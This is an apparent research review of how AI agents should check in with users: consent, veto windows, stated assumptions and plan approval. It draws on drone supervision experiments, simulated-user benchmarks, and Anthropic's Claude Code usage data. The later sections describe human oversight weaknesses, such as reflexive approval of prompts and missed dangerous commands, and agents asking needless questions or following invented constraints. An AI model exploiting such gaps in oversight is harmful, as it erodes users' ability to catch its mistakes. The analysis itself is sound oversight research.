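*Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, an article by Cummings and Mitchell, and *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, a 2005 report by Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, describe the same experiment. Both list ten men and two women with an average age of 26.3, and their main statistical results match to the last decimal. The article emphasises that operators trusted the automation too much, while the report emphasises that management by exception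 came out best on several measures. A 2005 master's thesis with the same title as the report also describes the experiment.

Each participant supervised four drones that had to destroy 19 targets in half an hour, each within a short time slot. The researchers divided the 12 people into four groups of three, which had different kinds of help:

- a table of the drones' targets and deadlines
- a coloured timeline with the same information
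- the timeline, plus warnings about busy periods and suggestions for relieving them
- the timeline, plus automatic arming and firing unless the operator objected

In the last group, a box appeared up to 30 seconds before each action, showing the target, the action and a countdown in seconds. Everyone did one calm session with seven unexpected events and one busy session with 13. These events included new targets and drones that had to return to base.

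The group with automatic firing had the highest scores, and its drones spent the least time waiting for attention. In the busy session it did significantly better than the group given suggestions, but not significantly better than the other two. The suggestions appear to have done harm. People who saw warnings about busy periods kept asking for later deadlines to smooth out the whole schedule, and neglected the drones that needed attention then.

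Cummings and Mitchell's experiment did not test consent, in which the computer proposes a shot and waits for approval. Mitchell and colleagues explain that they left out that level of automation because they considered it too similar to the levels they did test. Cummings and Mitchell compare the group that received suggestions, which did worst, with the consent condition of the 2002 study. But those suggestions were about the schedule, and the operators still armed and fired every weapon themselves.

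The experiment gives some evidence about errors when a system proceeds unless the operator objects. Commanders sometimes cancelled a target, notifying operators with a red text message and a sound. Operators destroyed eight cancelled targets anyway, seven of them in the busy session. The groups with automatic firing and the plain table made more of these errors than the other two groups, but the differences were not significant. Cummings and Mitchell see signs of automation bias, in which people don't look for evidence against what a computer proposes.

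With three people per group, that explanation is only a possibility. The operators with the table fired by hand and still hit cancelled targets, so automatic firing can't be the only cause. But it does change a distracted operator's usual error from missing a valid target to letting the drone destroy a cancelled one. The group with automatic firing could therefore have had the best overall score and also a more serious kind of error. Similarly, if a user overlooks a message about a dinner reservation, an agent that waits for approval never books one, while an agent that proceeds unless the user objects may book the wrong restaurant.

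The evidence that automatic firing kept people better informed is also weak. Cummings and Mitchell write that the group with automatic firing best understood what was happening, based on its answers to questions sent by text. Mitchell and colleagues report the same significance levels, but for an observer's ratings, which they used because the answers were inconsistent with those ratings. The ratings were based partly on how long drones sat at a target because the operator hadn't noticed them, and automatic firing shortens that time whether or not the operator notices the drones.

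The group also took about as long to reply to the questions as the group with the table, and longer than the other two groups. Mitchell and colleagues think these operators had to work harder to keep track of actions they weren't carrying out. If so, they had less clicking to do but still had much of the mental effort. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that proceeding unless the operator objects may be unsuitable for releasing weapons and better suited to less dangerous work such as reconnaissance.

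### Why the results differ

The experiments differed most in what they meant by "exception". In the 2004 and 2009 experiments, operators saw a proposal and almost always answered it, so exception was in practice consent with a deadline. In the armed-drone experiment, exception meant that the computer took over a task the other groups did by hand. That was almost certain to save time, and the scoring rewarded destroying targets on time.

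The length of the window also explains part of the difference. Only the second experiment by Ruff and colleagues varied it. People took an average of 11.7 seconds to check a picture. A 15-second window was long enough for most pictures but gave people a reason to rush. A 40-second window removed that pressure, but the default then rarely took effect. Neither window let people safely ignore most proposals, which is the purpose of a default.

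People may also refuse to use that permission when they know the computer makes mistakes. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes a later experiment in which participants took longer to plan routes with a high level of automation than with a lower one, because they spent the time checking an imperfect aid. So *a*, the user's attention in the cost formula, isn't always smaller for a notice than for a question, because a careful user who checks every notice spends as much time as one who approves every plan.

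Ruff and Calhoun also describe two experiments in which participants assigned jobs to drones and then planned the routes. Participants were faster when both steps had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other wasn't. The researchers think that people in the mixed arrangement lost track of what the computer would do at each step. Both levels in these experiments involved more than consent and exception, so the result applies to agents only loosely. But it suggests a drawback to choosing each action's form of check-in according to its stakes. If an agent asks before it pays but only gives notice before it sends a message, the user may wrongly wait to be asked about the message. The wording can help, for instance if every notice states the time the agent will act.

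All of these operators sat at a screen with nothing else to do, in missions of about 15 to 30 minutes. Ruff and colleagues expect people to leave more to the computer in longer sessions, as their attention fades. An agent's user may be in a meeting or asleep, and then every countdown runs out. The finding that consent and exception lead to the same accuracy depended on people answering, so it shouldn't apply to agents. The pressure from a short window is more likely to apply, at least to users who are at the screen when the notice arrives.

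### Objecting early or late

Dekker and Woods studied the dilemma of when to step in by examining proposals to let aircraft choose their own routes while air traffic controllers intervened only when necessary. Nobody had built such a system, so the researchers invented incidents that it might produce. They taught the proposed rules to four working controllers, an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher, then asked them to resolve each incident together using still pictures of a radar screen.

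In one incident, an aircraft's radio failed just after the crew had reported starting a climb. Its altitude reports had stopped as well, and a rush-hour stream of traffic was about to cross its path. The group considered one response after another:

1. Take control of all the incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart. Another controller objected that suddenly taking over so many aircraft would be "a mad scramble", and five miles might be twice the distance they needed.
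2. Leave the aircraft in charge, but have every pilot announce each manoeuvre beforehand. A controller who was already busy couldn't have listened to all of them.
3. Take control of only the aircraft at the front. Nobody would then know what the ones behind were going to do, and mixing the two kinds of control could bring aircraft closer together.
4. Warn the other pilots. The controllers couldn't say where the silent aircraft was heading, so the warning would have told the pilots little.

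At the end, one controller asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?" Another pointed out that the pilots could see the aircraft better on their own displays.

Dekker and Woods conclude that stepping in is difficult both early and late. Early on, controllers don't know which aircraft the problem will affect, so they have to restrict many of them, with little evidence to justify the delays. If they wait for evidence, they know which aircraft to restrict but may have too little time to give detailed instructions. Similarly, supervisors of newly automated steelworks in the 1970s often let faults get worse because they couldn't tell how their own correction would combine with the one the computer was already making.

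Experience may not solve the problem either. After a late intervention and a narrow escape, a controller is likely to step in earlier next time. But after stepping in early, the controller can't tell whether it was necessary, and so may gradually drift back to waiting.

Dekker and Woods argue that an alarm wouldn't remove the dilemma, because somebody has to decide when it should go off. An early alarm flags many problems that would have resolved themselves, and a late one leaves the controller to take over in the middle of a crisis. They recommend a system that reports how much effort it is using to keep things on track, so that the supervisor can ask questions and make a small correction before a full takeover is needed.

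The study is a discussion among six people, and it did not measure how well anyone intervened. The group had no hard time limit, so real controllers would probably find late intervention harder than the participants did. But the researchers chose incidents that would expose weaknesses in the proposed system, so the discussions don't show how often the dilemma would arise.

An agent's user has an easier decision than the controllers when the agent announces a single action. A notice that the agent will book the Italian restaurant at six o'clock contains most of what the user needs in order to object, and the user would learn nothing more by waiting until half past five. The dilemma returns when an agent works alone for a long time. Suppose an agent is planning a trip to Japan, and after ten minutes its notes mention only hotels in Tokyo. It may be about to turn to Kyoto, in which case an objection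 would waste time. After an hour the user can be sure that it has forgotten Kyoto, but by then it has arranged all the trains and restaurants around Tokyo. A message such as "I can't find a hotel in Kyoto within your budget, so I'm looking at day trips from Tokyo" would let the user make a small correction before those arrangements are made.

### Confirming in passing

Designers of telephone services that recognise speech face a smaller version of the choice between asking for consent and proceeding unless the user objects. A service that sells train tickets may get the caller's words wrong. With explicit confirmation, it asks "Did you say Boston?" and waits for an answer. With implicit confirmation, it repeats what it recognised while asking for the next detail, as in "To Boston. On what day?" If the caller answers "Friday" without correcting the city, the service keeps Boston. This is an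 act-with-notice default, except that the caller signals agreement by answering a different question.

Explicit confirmation adds an exchange for every detail, even those the service recognized correctly, while implicit confirmation adds none when the service is right. When it is wrong, the caller has to ignore the question about the day, reject Boston and give the right city. A plain "no" is a confusing answer to "On what day?", and a service set to recognize only days of the week may not understand "Austin". Some callers will also answer the question before they notice that the city is wrong.

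The choice depends on how often this happens. Take some invented figures. An explicit question takes 5 seconds, and correcting a mistake after it takes another 10. Correcting a mistake after implicit confirmation takes 20 seconds, and a mistake that the caller misses costs two minutes later on. For simplicity, callers catch every mistake when the service asks explicitly. If the service mishears 10 percent of cities, the averages are:

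| Share of mistakes callers catch in passing | Explicit | Implicit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 6 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 80% | 6 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 50% | 6 seconds | 7 seconds |

With a catch rate of 80 percent, implicit confirmation is quicker as long as the service mishears fewer than about 17 percent of cities. With a catch rate of 50 percent, the limit is about 8 percent. A service that can estimate its own confidence could choose between implicit and explicit confirmation using thresholds like Horvitz's. It could also wait until the end to check, asking, "Boston, Friday morning, one adult. Is that right?", which is plan approval.

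An agent that runs on a language model can usually understand "no, Austin, and Friday is fine", so a correction should take less time than in this example. If the conversation is in writing, the user can also reread what the agent assumed, which isn't possible with a spoken "To Boston". Both differences favour confirming in passing. But an assumption is easier to miss in a longer written message. "I'll invite the Chens for Friday. Should I mention the parking?" draws attention to the parking, and the user may answer without noticing that Friday is the wrong day.

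### What an objection can still prevent

Even a user who catches every mistake may be too late to prevent all the harm, and the three variants of acting with notice differ in this respect.

| Variant | What an objection can prevent | What it can't prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice before the action | The whole action, if the objection arrives within the veto window | Anything, once the window has closed |
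| Notice after the action, with an undo | Whatever the undo reverses, such as a restaurant booking | Effects that began at once, such as a fee or a message someone has read |
| Assumption stated in the finished answer | Any use of the answer | The work already spent on it, and anything people did with it before the user noticed |

A notice before the action looks safest, because an objection can stop everything. But the user has to see it in time, and users may have much longer to notice a completed booking. Let *S* be the part of *L*, the loss from a missed mistake, that occurs as soon as the agent acts. If users catch a share *b* of mistakes during the veto window, the notice before the action saves an average of *b*·*L* per mistake. If they catch a share *c* in time to undo them, the notice afterwards saves *c*·(*L* − *S*). Ignoring the time spent on corrections, the undo is better when

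*S*/*L* < 1 − *b*/*c*.

Suppose a ten-minute veto window catches 20 percent of mistakes, while free cancellation until the next day catches 60 percent. The undo is then better if less than two thirds of the loss occurs immediately. If a mistake loses 100 minutes in total (*L*), 30 of them immediately (*S*), the window saves an average of 20 minutes per mistake and the undo saves 42. When a drone fires a missile, the whole loss is immediate, so an undo is worthless and a veto window is the only variant that can help.

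An agent can also combine the two by waiting ten minutes for an objection and then making a booking that the user can still cancel. If users then catch 60 percent of the mistakes they missed during the wait, the combination saves about 54 minutes per mistake. But it also delays every correct booking by ten minutes, which matters when tables are going quickly.

The damage from a wrong assumption in a finished answer depends on how much work rests on it. If the agent wrote the wrong time in a one-paragraph invitation, a new draft takes seconds. If it assumed the wrong currency at the start of a long financial model, an objection at the end may mean redoing most of the work. The agent could state such an assumption when it makes it and keep working, so that an early objection saves most of the effort. An objection also comes too late once the user has shared the answer. If they have already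 forwarded the invitation to the Chens, they have to send a second message with the correct time and an apology.

Many jobs involve different kinds of actions, so a single notice for the whole job can be a poor fit. The dinner agent could book the table immediately but wait until a veto window has passed before texting the Chens. The controllers' difficulties suggest that the user should also be able to object to one part without taking over the rest. If the only button is "stop", a user who only wants to eat half an hour later must either accept the wrong time or arrange the whole dinner alone.

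## Tests with simulated users: asking or assuming

The drone experiments had between 12 and 24 participants each, and recruiting enough people to try an agent on hundreds of tasks would be slow and expensive. Many researchers therefore use simulated users instead. The usual method has four steps:

1. Take a task that states everything the agent needs, and whose result a program or another model can check.
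2. Delete one or more details from the request.
3. Give the agent the shortened request and the simulated user the complete one, so that it can supply a missing detail if the agent asks.
4. Score the result against the complete task.

Researchers can also run the agent on the complete request, and on the shortened one with nobody to ask. The difference between the two scores is the loss from the missing details. The share of that loss the agent recovers when it can ask questions shows how useful its questions were.

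### Questions in software tasks

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, used this method on 500 reports of problems in open-source software, each with tests that show whether a fix works. The language model GPT-4o shortened the reports and also played the user. It could answer only from the full report, though it also knew which files needed changing. Agents required to ask questions solved up to 74 percent more problems than they did from the short reports alone. Depending on the model, their success rate was 54 to 89 percent of what it was with full reports.

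Those agents had to ask. In a second experiment, the researchers mixed short and full reports and let the agents decide whether to ask. When told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions about 56 percent of the short reports and 8 percent of the full ones. When told that asking was critical to success, it asked about 82 percent of the short reports and 3 percent of the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instructions. Llama 3.1 70B, told to check that it had all the necessary information, asked about 91 percent of the short reports and 95 percent of the full ones, so it asked whether or not information was missing. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may judge better when to ask. But the 74 percent figure measures how much answers help an agent that is forced to ask, and an agent that decides for itself will gain less.

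A simulated user answers six questions as readily as three, so a test that counts only solved problems doesn't reward an agent for asking fewer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to be more selective about its questions. Training rewarded questions that were specific to the problem and whose answers were in the full report but not in the short one. It gave more reward for questions about the most helpful kinds of information, above all what exactly goes wrong. They then compared CLARITI with larger models on 250 short reports. Each model asked all its questions at the start, and the same coding agent did the work.

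| Who asked | Problems solved | Questions per report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three problems out of 250, so the two did equally well. CLARITI recovered about three quarters of the loss while asking two fewer questions per report than GPT-5. For both models, only 37 percent of the questions asked for something that the short report lacked and the full one contained, so CLARITI got roughly one useful answer per report and GPT-5 nearly two. CLARITI probably kept up because it asked for more valuable information. About 26 percent of its questions were about the error itself, compared with 10 percent of GPT-5's.

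Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that unanswerable questions do harm. When they left out the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4 percent, barely better than not asking. But the share of questions that were answerable fell only from 37 to 34 percent. GPT-5 nano had the same 34 percent share and solved 29.6 percent of the problems, so something else must account for part of the drop in success.

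The number of questions is only a rough measure of burden. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) used a scripted user and counted how many exchanges a coding agent needed to settle each missing detail. The averages ranged from 1.5 for GPT5-Coder to 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder. A request for the version number and a request for a ten-line program that reproduces the bug count equally here, but the people in Venkatakrishnan and colleagues' experiment found hard questions far more tiring than easy ones.

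### Research agents that state an assumption

A software agent's fix can be checked with tests. A research agent searches the web and writes a long report with citations, and that report can be well supported but answer a different question from the user's. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three research agents.

To learn what people leave out, Wen and colleagues first collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent. In 176 cases, the researcher's final query contained information that the first one lacked, usually the scope of the question, a precise technical term or a preference about the answer. They then removed the same kinds of detail from the questions in three existing tests and scored each report against the complete question.

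One question was about using an inhaled drug, tranexamic acid, to stop bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. With every kind of detail removed, average scores fell by between 26 and 65 percent, depending on the agent and the test. The share of citations that supported the agent's claims didn't change significantly, so a user who checked the sources would find no sign that the report answers a different question.

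Wen and colleagues sorted the runs by whether the agent asked the user for clarification instead of answering, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. The table gives the range across the three tests for questions with every kind of detail removed.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Unaware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
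| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

Nobody had told the agents that a question might be incomplete. A reminder might have led them to ask more often, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.

Most surprisingly, Wen and colleagues found that the runs with a stated assumption lost more quality than the unaware runs in three of four conditions. There was one condition for each kind of missing detail and one for all of them together.

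The comparison doesn't support the conclusion that agents should keep their assumptions to themselves. The agents decided when to state an assumption, and they may have noticed only the worst gaps, as Wen and colleagues suggest. When a gap is small, an agent can often guess what the user meant without realising that it is guessing.

Some invented figures show how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 100 questions have a small gap, which lowers the score by 10 points, and 100 have a large gap, which lowers it by 40. The agent notices 10 of the small gaps and 50 of the large ones, and stating an assumption recovers 5 points each time. The runs with a stated assumption then lose an average of 30 points and the unaware runs about 21, although stating the assumption helped every time. A fair test would use the same incomplete questions and require the agent to state its assumption in a random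 selection of runs.

The scoring also leaves out the main reason for stating an assumption, which is that a user can read it and object. A report that begins "I assumed you meant bleeding in the lungs" gets the same low score as one that never mentions the choice, but the first could save a doctor from reading ten pages about the wrong organ. The test measures how often the agent guesses wrong and how much quality that loses, but without a reader it can't measure how often someone would catch a wrong guess. It also can't show how well asking works, because nobody answered the agents' questions and those runs ended.

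### Users who make requests in their own words

In most of these tests, a model deletes details as instructed. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead let the simulated user decide what to leave out. A language model received a complete task and a person's profile, such as a retired traveller on a small budget or a manager with a deadline. It then wrote the request as that person might, and could omit a requirement, describe it loosely or add one of its own. It also answered up to five questions from the agent.

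The researchers tested nine agents on 74 tasks. Each task required the agent either to find information on live websites or to take actions, such as booking a stay, on copies of real websites. On average, agents met 69 percent of the requirements when they received the original instructions and 44 percent when a simulated person made the request.

The agents seldom asked questions during information tasks. GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 23 percent of these runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 12 percent. The other seven agents asked in fewer than 5 percent, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, which never asked. On action tasks, the share of runs with at least one question ranged from 3 percent for Grok 4.6 to 54 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

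The nine agents asked 609 questions, and only 24 percent of these sought a requirement that the user had left out. Another 53 percent were about a requirement the user had already stated, and 23 percent had nothing to do with any requirement. Some of the 53 percent were probably requests for confirmation rather than wasted questions. On action tasks, agents asked questions in 78 percent of the runs where the user wanted to review something first, mostly to confirm, and in only 16 percent of the runs where the user told them to act. So these agents were fairly good at checking in when the user had asked them to, but poor at noticing on their own that something was missing.

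Better questions would have fixed only part of the problem. Among the runs that scored lower than runs with the original instructions, 60 percent failed because the agent acted on something the user had said but got it wrong. Another 17 percent lost points only on requirements the user never mentioned. On information tasks, agents that asked about an omitted requirement went on to meet it in only 10 of 33 cases.

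To test directly whether asking helps, the researchers reran GPT-6 Astra with the same requests and made it ask at least one question before acting. Success on the simulated people's requests went from 43 to 42 percent, which could easily be chance, and the agent took about nine more steps per run. On action tasks with the original, complete instructions, success fell from 58 to 47 percent. The simulated user had answered the agent's questions with constraints that weren't in the task, such as a year for which the website had no data, and the agent had followed them.

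This looks like the opposite of the software result, where forced questions helped a great deal. One likely reason is that the simulated user in *Ambig-SWE* admitted when it didn't have the information, whereas here 78 percent of its answers added details that weren't in the task and 9 percent contradicted the task. Real people also think of new wishes when asked. An agent that followed those wishes would be doing its job, but this scoring counts it as a failure if the result no longer matches the original task.

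The scoring penalizes runs even more heavily when the user wants to review first. In 138 of the 343 action runs that lost points, the agent had correctly stopped because the user wanted a draft, wanted to check something or planned to finish the job themselves. The checker failed all 138 because nobody had sent or booked anything.

The simulated users weren't consistent about these stops either. After seeing the agent's reply, they rated it 3.7 out of 5 on average and said the job was done in 62 percent of cases. When they then learned that nothing had changed on the website, the average rating fell to 1.9, and they said the job was done in only 7 percent of cases. The model still had the original instruction to complete the transaction. In one task, a cautious older client wanted a fixed price before any offer went out to a freelancer. Two agents prepared the offer and stopped, but one got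 5 out of 5 and the other got 2. A simulated user's satisfaction score is therefore a poor basis for judging plan approval.

### When the answer arrives

In a long task, an answer can come too late to help. To measure this, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents 84 tasks with incomplete instructions and no way to ask questions. A message later supplied the missing detail as if the user had just remembered it. The message arrived after the agent had taken 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the number of actions it normally needed with complete instructions.

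The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Goal" means the agent didn't know what to produce, and "input" means it didn't know which data to use.

| Task and missing detail | Complete from the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short jobs with software tools, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
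| Short jobs with software tools, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Code repair, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Code repair, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the short jobs, learning the goal after 10 percent of the work was almost as good as knowing it from the start. Learning it after 30 percent gave only a quarter of the benefit. An agent that has picked the wrong tools has usually used most of its 6 to 20 actions by the time it can change course. In code repair, learning the goal near the end still helped a lot, perhaps because an agent can rewrite a file more easily than it can take back its earlier actions.

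These figures do not fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. In code repair, late answers about the goal or the input were clearly better than none. In the short jobs, a late answer about the goal made almost no difference, and only a late answer about the input was noticeably worse than none. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so a gap of a few points means little. A third set of tasks, from a simulated office, was so hard that agents succeeded at most 29 percent of the time even with complete instructions, and timing had no clear effect.

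Gulati and colleagues also recorded when agents asked questions if allowed to. In 100 office sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked in 52, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43 percent of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the short jobs, that would have been too late for a question about the goal. GPT-5.2 asked more often but succeeded in 3 percent of its sessions, compared with 11 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the two models differ in many other ways.

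The late messages are also relevant to acting with notice, because an agent that guesses the goal and hears the right one later is in the same position as an agent whose user objects to an assumption halfway through. In a short job, the objection has to come almost at once, so the agent has to state its assumption before it starts and the user has to be there to read it. In code repair, a user who checks in an hour later can still correct the assumption.

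### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how 451 people and 31 language models played customers in 165 tasks from a test of customer-service agents. The models were too cooperative and too similar to one another. They gave all their details at the start, showed little uncertainty and, when the agent made a mistake, quietly changed course where people would push back. Agents therefore succeeded more often with the models than with people.

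The simulated users were also too generous. GPT-5.1 rated the agents higher overall than people did, by 18 percent of the scale. On an index of resemblance to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while one group of people scored 92.7 against the others. Models that were more capable in general didn't reliably resemble people more closely. The people were paid to act out someone else's request, so customers with their own money at stake may differ from the models even more.

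Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. That is much more than the difference between CLARITI and GPT-5. Agents looked worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones with simulated users than with real participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

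Simulated users lack four traits of real users that matter most for check-ins. A simulated user doesn't tire, so its hundredth answer is as careful as its first. Questions don't annoy it, so it never closes the window or types "whatever you think". Its instructions usually contain the complete task, while many of the people in Tix's study worked out what they wanted by answering questions. It also reads every message as soon as it arrives, whereas most of Anthropic's testers let a dangerous command through and the users of Electric Elves were often away from their desks.

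Most of these omissions make asking look better than it would be in practice, where a real user may answer late, carelessly or not at all. Stating an assumption also gets no credit for the errors that a reader would catch. Such a test therefore favours asking, unless the simulated user makes things up, as it did in Li, Cao and colleagues' runs.

The tests also cover the four forms unevenly. Nearly all of them let the agent word its questions freely, so they mix open questions with offered options and don't show which works better. The exception is Dong and colleagues' work on the value of information, which allowed only options. Plan approval comes up only when a simulated user happens to want a review. Acting with notice is tested only in part. Wen and colleagues' agents stated their assumptions, but nobody read them, while the corrections that Gulati and colleagues' agents received were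 to assumptions the agents had never stated. None of the tests included a veto window.

Researchers could fill some of these gaps without recruiting human participants. They could have the agent announce its assumption and let the simulated user see only one notice in five, or spot only half of the errors in the notices it sees. Repeating the same tasks at different rates would show how attentive a user has to be for acting with notice to work as well as asking. Measuring how attentive real users are would still require experiments with people.

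## Records of deployed agents and users' stated preferences

Records of real use show how people treat an agent when they are doing their own work and aren't being paid to take part in a study. They show what users accepted, refused and interrupted, but seldom whether those decisions were right. The companies that sell agents hold these records and decide what to publish. Anthropic has released detailed figures for one product, its coding agent Claude Code. The makers of two other coding agents, Jules and Devin, have mainly described how their agents check in, and those descriptions have changed several times since 2024.

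### Why Claude Code stops, and why users stop it

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. It used Claude to classify why Claude stopped on its own in 500,000 turns and why users interrupted it 500,000 times. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
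| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
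| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude's most common reason for stopping, by a wide margin, was to offer the user a choice of approaches. It did this almost three times as often as it stopped to ask what a vague request meant. Such choices come up often in software work because a programmer can usually build the same feature in several ways. An agent for everyday errands would probably stop for different reasons, since someone who wants a dinner reservation cares about the restaurant, not how the agent books it.

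The product may also encourage an agent to offer options. Claude Code has a tool for asking clarifying questions, and Anthropic's developer guide explains that Claude writes both the questions and the possible answers. The work then pauses until the user replies. An agent with only a text box might ask more open questions.

Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing context or correct something. In some of these cases Claude presumably should have asked and didn't. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of when it is unsure, but adds that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. In Li, Cao and colleagues' tests with simulated users, only about a quarter of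 the agents' questions sought something the user had left out. The Claude Code study has no comparable figure.

### From approving each action to watching

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions.

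Anthropic's explanation is that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the older terms, they choose to move from management by consent to management by exception.

The figures fit this explanation, but they don't show that experienced users object more often. Users who have turned the prompts off can no longer object by refusing one and have to interrupt instead, so interruptions would rise even if the total number of objections stayed the same. Many interruptions also aren't objections to the work. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they do so to supply context or a correction in only about 3 turns out of 100.

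The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of experience from differences between people. It covers only those who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have wanted fewer prompts from their first week. Anthropic notes that they may also take on harder jobs, which need more correction, and that its default settings steer new users towards approval.

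Short turns are easy to watch, and half of all turns lasted no more than about 45 seconds. But one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes in October 2025, and by January 2026 that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes. Few people will watch a screen for that long, and someone who checks only at the end faces the difficulty Dekker and Woods described, of stepping in after much of the work has gone the wrong way.

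Anthropic also examined about a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in 87 percent of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes labeled them as involving a person when none was involved. Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

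Going by that last figure, acting first and offering an undo seems suitable for nearly every individual action, but a long job may still include one that can't be undone. If irreversible actions occurred at random, a job of 100 actions would have a 55 percent chance of including at least one. An agent could still proceed with notice for most of such a job, as long as it recognised any action that needed approval.

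### Why users reject more plans than commands

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans they were asked to approve, but only 3 percent of the permission prompts. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely and approve many prompts by reflex. That is plausible, because a plan describes the work in ordinary language before it starts, while a prompt shows a command and interrupts whatever the user is doing.

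However, one rate is per plan and the other is per prompt. A plan covers a whole job, which can bring many prompts. If a user refuses each prompt with a probability of 3 percent, independently of the others, the chance of at least one refusal in 16 prompts is 39 percent. So the same user could be about as likely to refuse at least one prompt during such a job as to reject its plan.

Plans may also deserve rejection more often than routine commands, since each plan contains many guesses about what the user wants. A plan that rests on ten independent guesses, each 95 percent likely to be right, has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one wrong. A command to list the files in a folder involves hardly any guessing.

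A plan can also lead users to change their minds, because many people learn what they want by reading a proposal, much as Tix's users did by answering questions. In its training material, Anthropic advises engineers to start in plan mode, where Claude can read the code but not change it, and to correct the plan before Claude writes any code. For someone who works this way, rejecting the first draft is a normal step. Rejecting a plan is also easy, because nothing needs undoing. The published figure doesn't show whether a request for one small change counts as a rejection.

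Without knowing why users reject plans, we can't tell from the rejection rate what share of the wrong ones they catch. In one invented case, 40 percent of plans are wrong, and users reject 90 percent of the wrong plans and 5 percent of the good ones. In another, only 10 percent are wrong, and users reject half of those, plus 38 percent of the good plans because reading them prompted a better idea. Users reject about 39 percent of all plans in both cases, so the logs would look the same.

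Users refuse about 30 of every 1,000 prompts, and this low rate is just as hard to interpret. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, users must have refused at least 29 of those 30 for other reasons, such as preferring to run the command later. Only trials, such as Anthropic's with 1,053 testers, can measure what share of dangerous commands users catch.

Closer reading probably explains only part of the gap between 39 and 3, because plans and prompts differ in other ways that would produce a gap even if users read both equally closely.

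### How users got rid of prompts

Settings are better evidence of what users want than approvals are, because changing a setting takes a deliberate step. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that let some kind of command run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules were very broad, such as permission to run any Python program, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

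A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts, and 62 percent of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a prompt for a command. The 62 percent figure overstates how many users want to be rid of prompts, since a single click on "don't ask again" may cover only one harmless command.

Anthropic then changed the default. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its subscription plans used an automated check instead of most prompts, unless the user had already chosen another setting. The check allows actions that look safe and blocks those that look risky. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the prompts come back. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

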